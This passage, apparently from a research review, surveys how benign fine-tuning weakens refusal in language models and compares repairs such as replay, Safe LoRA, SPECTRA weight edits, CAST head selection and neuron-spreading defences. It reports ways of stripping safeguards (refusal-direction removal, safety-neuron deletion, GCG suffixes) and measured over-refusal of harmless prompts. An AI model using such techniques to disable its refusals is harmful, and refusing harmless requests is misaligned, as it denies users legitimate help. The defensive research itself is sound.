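| Mistral, imitation | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% | 0.72 |
| Mistral, distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% | 0.98 |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% | 0.96 |
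| Llama, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% | 1 |
| Llama, no replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% | 0.89 |
| Llama, imitation | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% | 0.83 |
| Llama, distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% | 0.995 |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% | 0.99 |

Without replay, harmful compliance rose in both models under all six task orders, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the order. Training on science questions raised Llama's attack success rate to only 10.4% when they came first, but the rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. Testing a task on a fresh model can therefore understate the harm it does later in a sequence.

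Fine-tuning without replay made Llama answer far more harmful requests, but it also removed most of the model's excessive caution on the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-hard. Imitation nearly eliminated harmful compliance in Mistral, but the model then refused two thirds of those harmless prompts. Task scores did not reflect these changes; Mistral's average code score stayed between 53 and 54 with or without replay.

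A control run with as many updates as the replay runs, but without the replay losses, gave nearly the same results as ordinary fine-tuning. The replay runs therefore differed from ordinary fine-tuning because of the replay losses rather than the training schedule. The pattern also held over three seeds for one of the task orders.

Similarity to the original refusal direction did not correspond to how often models answered harmful prompts. In Mistral, the model trained without replay and the one trained with imitation had almost the same cosine similarity to that direction, but one answered 70% of harmful prompts and the other 1%. Distillation barely changed the direction and preserved most of the original model's harmful compliance.

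Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also removed each model's own refusal direction to test whether refusal still depended on it. In Llama, this eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after imitation. The imitation-trained model may refuse through another direction, or the same direction may matter at a different layer. Testing one layer per model with 60 prompts is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

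Another test applied Safe LoRA after training. Llama's attack success rate fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, and its refusals on OR-Bench-hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Both numbers moved slightly more than halfway back to the original model's values, as they might if Safe LoRA mostly shrank the fine-tuning update.

### Training for both objectives at once

Replay is one form of joint training, which is the natural test for a trade-off. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* writes the usual version as

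total loss = task loss + ρ·(safety loss),

where ρ sets the weight on safety. Training one model for each of several values of ρ traces out the combinations of scores that the method can reach.

The distillation result for Llama comes close to disproving a trade-off between safety and utility. The model scored within about three points of the original on harmful and harmless prompts, and its average code score was 53.9, compared with 52.8 without replay. Ten safety examples had similarly restored refusal in Guo and colleagues' models. But the original Llama refused nearly three quarters of the OR-Bench-hard prompts, and distillation preserved this behavior too, so the result does not show that a model can reliably refuse harmful requests and also answer borderline harmless ones. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado made half of Mistral's replay examples harmless, refusals on OR-Bench-hard fell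 by 11 to 15 points, and compliance with harmful requests rose by 1 to 6 points.

Joint training can fail to produce a model that does well on both objectives even when such a model is possible. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents, which are models that act through software tools, for safety, for helpfulness and for both. Across all the runs, gains on one objective came with proportional losses on the other (R² = 0.77), and training for both only produced another point along this linear trade-off. Yet some of the models that had supplied the training data scored highly on both. An agent could do so with the fairly simple strategy of gathering information and then offering the user clear options without taking direct action.

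The apparent limit on improving both safety and general ability also depends on where training starts and which weights it can change. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) taught two small Qwen models about safety before their usual final training. Reinforcement learning on a balanced mixture of safety and general prompts then improved both safety and general scores, with or without the earlier stage, but the models given that stage finished higher on both. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* added 4,000 to 20,000 general examples to 4,000 safety examples. Under full fine-tuning, more general data preserved more ability but weakened the gain in safety. LoRA safety training largely preserved ability, so the paper's phrase "inherent trade-off" fits full fine-tuning better than it fits the two objectives.

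### Finding the cause, and a repair by editing weights

If refusal falls, researchers cannot tell why from scores alone. Activation patching can help them locate the damage, and a matched control like the one Lee and colleagues used for frozen layers can test whether particular weights are responsible.

In November 2026, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues reported a repair called SPECTRA that also gave a clue about the cause. They compared the original Llama-2 chat model with its medical version at layer 13. With r as the refusal direction, W as a weight matrix that writes to the hidden state and x as its input, the signal written along r is r·Wx. The drop between the original model (1) and the fine-tuned one (2) splits into two parts:

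r·W₁x₁ − r·W₂x₂ = r·(W₁ − W₂)x₂ + r·W₁(x₁ − x₂).

The first part on the right comes from changed weights at that layer, and the rest comes from changed inputs. On harmful prompts, the refusal signal dropped by about a quarter, and almost none of the drop came from the layer's own weights. This is direct evidence that domain fine-tuning weakens the refusal signal through earlier layers. It does not show that the weaker signal caused refusals to fail, because this model still refused every plain AdvBench request.

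SPECTRA adds the missing signal without further training. It changes the weights to

W′ = W + α·r rᵀΠW,

where Π keeps the output directions that are most active on harmful prompts and α sets the strength. The edit therefore pushes the hidden state along r more strongly when the output resembles those produced by harmful prompts. The table shows attack success rates before and after the edit, with the average change on five general tests and the change in refusals of ordinary Alpaca instructions, both in percentage points. GCG is an attack that adds an adversarial suffix.

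| Fine-tuned model | Plain requests | GCG | Harmful requests from its field | General tests | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 0 → 0% | 31 → 6% | 28.8 → 11.6% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Llama-2, law | 0 → 0% | 66 → 43% | 17.0 → 6.5% | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama-2, finance | 0 → 0% | 62 → 47% | 8.5 → 7.0% | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 1 → 0% | 36 → 0% | 20.0 → 5.4% | −0.1 | +0.3 |
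| Gemma-2, finance | 21 → 0% | 66 → 1% | 71.8 → 7.0% | −2.0 | +1.3 |

The edit lowered test scores most where it restored the most refusal. The Gemma model fine-tuned on finance lost five points on one general test and 1.3 points on finance questions. Medical scores did not change in either medical model. This suggests that much of the refusal missing from these models was compatible with what they had learned.

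Chhabra and colleagues call the effect on general ability statistically negligible, but their tests could not have detected a small loss. All the general scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per test. At that size, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about four points. Alpaca instructions are also an easy test of excessive refusal, because few of them sound dangerous. XSTest and OR-Bench-hard revealed much more about excessive refusal in the results with replay.

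### Mapping conflict by attention head

Some evidence about location is more informative than overlap. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, developed a method called CAST for the reverse problem, in which safety training reduces general ability. Before training, they score each attention head h on how strongly the gradients of the two objectives oppose each other there:

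O(h) = (1 − cos(g_safety, g_utility)) / 2.

This is 0 if the gradients agree and 1 if they point in opposite directions. They then switch off each head in turn and rank the heads by how much this changes general accuracy (rank G) and refusal (rank R), with both ranks running from 0 to 1. The conflict score is

C(h) = O(h) × exp(G − R).

Suppose two heads both have O = 0.7. The first matters mostly for general ability, with G = 0.9 and R = 0.2, and scores 1.41. The second matters mostly for refusal, with the ranks reversed, and scores 0.35, so safety training should do less damage through it.

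They tested this by training different quarters of the heads on the same 10,000 safety examples. The table gives average general accuracy, then average safety score.

| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
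| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

In Qwen, training the lowest-conflict heads preserved 18 points more general accuracy than training the highest-conflict heads, with a slightly better safety score. Because the groups were matched, this is good evidence that the location of training matters. But training fewer heads mattered even more than choosing them well. Training a random quarter of the heads gave most of the improvement over training all of them, and using the conflict map to choose the heads added another two to four points.

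Plain overlap shows only whether both objectives use a head. A conflict map also shows whether they push it in opposite directions and how much each depends on it. Two objectives that use the same head and would change it in the same way overlap completely there but have a conflict score of zero. Springer and colleagues' Overlap Score also weights changes in the model's weights by sensitivity, but it requires those changes from a finished run, while CAST requires only the starting model.

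The map is less stable than these results suggest. When Cai and colleagues built it from 100 general-knowledge questions instead of 500, Qwen's highest-conflict heads became almost as safe to train as its lowest (73.9 against 74.7). When they built it from mathematics problems, the lowest-conflict group was no longer the best one to train in either Llama or Qwen. They suggest that the method underrates heads that are needed for reasoning, because switching off one head seldom breaks a chain of reasoning. The method also covers only one kind of attention matrix and leaves out the MLP blocks.

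A map of the cosine between the refusal and task gradients at each attention head could fail altogether for benign fine-tuning. If safety training has left the refusal gradient at or near zero, the cosine is undefined or mostly noise, even at heads where task training is about to damage refusal.

### Spreading refusal over more neurons

If refusal is fragile because it depends mostly on a few neurons, spreading it more widely should make it robust. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tried this with ABS-Align. They switched off the main safety neurons a few at a time while training the model to refuse without them, then switched them back on. On Llama-3-8B, this lowered the harmfulness score of an attack that deletes safety neurons from 0.81 to 0.11 out of 1, and that of an attack that removes the refusal direction from 0.75 to 0.05. This concentration in a few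 neurons seems to explain why such deletions work. But jailbreaks that only reword the prompt also became less effective, so the training must have strengthened refusal in other ways too.

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) spreads refusal across more neurons during benign fine-tuning. After Llama-3.1-8B had learned to classify sentiment, deleting its safety neurons led to unsafe replies to 89% of harmful prompts without the defence and 4% with it. Task accuracy was 93% without the defence and 92% with it. Fixing the list of safety neurons at the start instead of updating it raised the unsafe share from 4% to 29%, which is further evidence that such lists go out of date during training. The task and safety gradients opposed each other in a large fraction of steps, but one model still did well at both objectives, so frequent gradient conflict did not amount to a severe trade-off.

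These attacks delete neurons, remove directions or reword prompts, whereas benign fine-tuning can destroy refusal while leaving the safety neurons intact. To test whether spreading refusal across more neurons protects against benign fine-tuning, one could fine-tune an ABS-Align model and a control model on the same harmless data, with the control trained beforehand on the same refusal examples but with no neurons switched off. If the ABS-Align model kept more of its refusals, the concentration of refusal in a few neurons would be part of the reason benign fine-tuning does harm.
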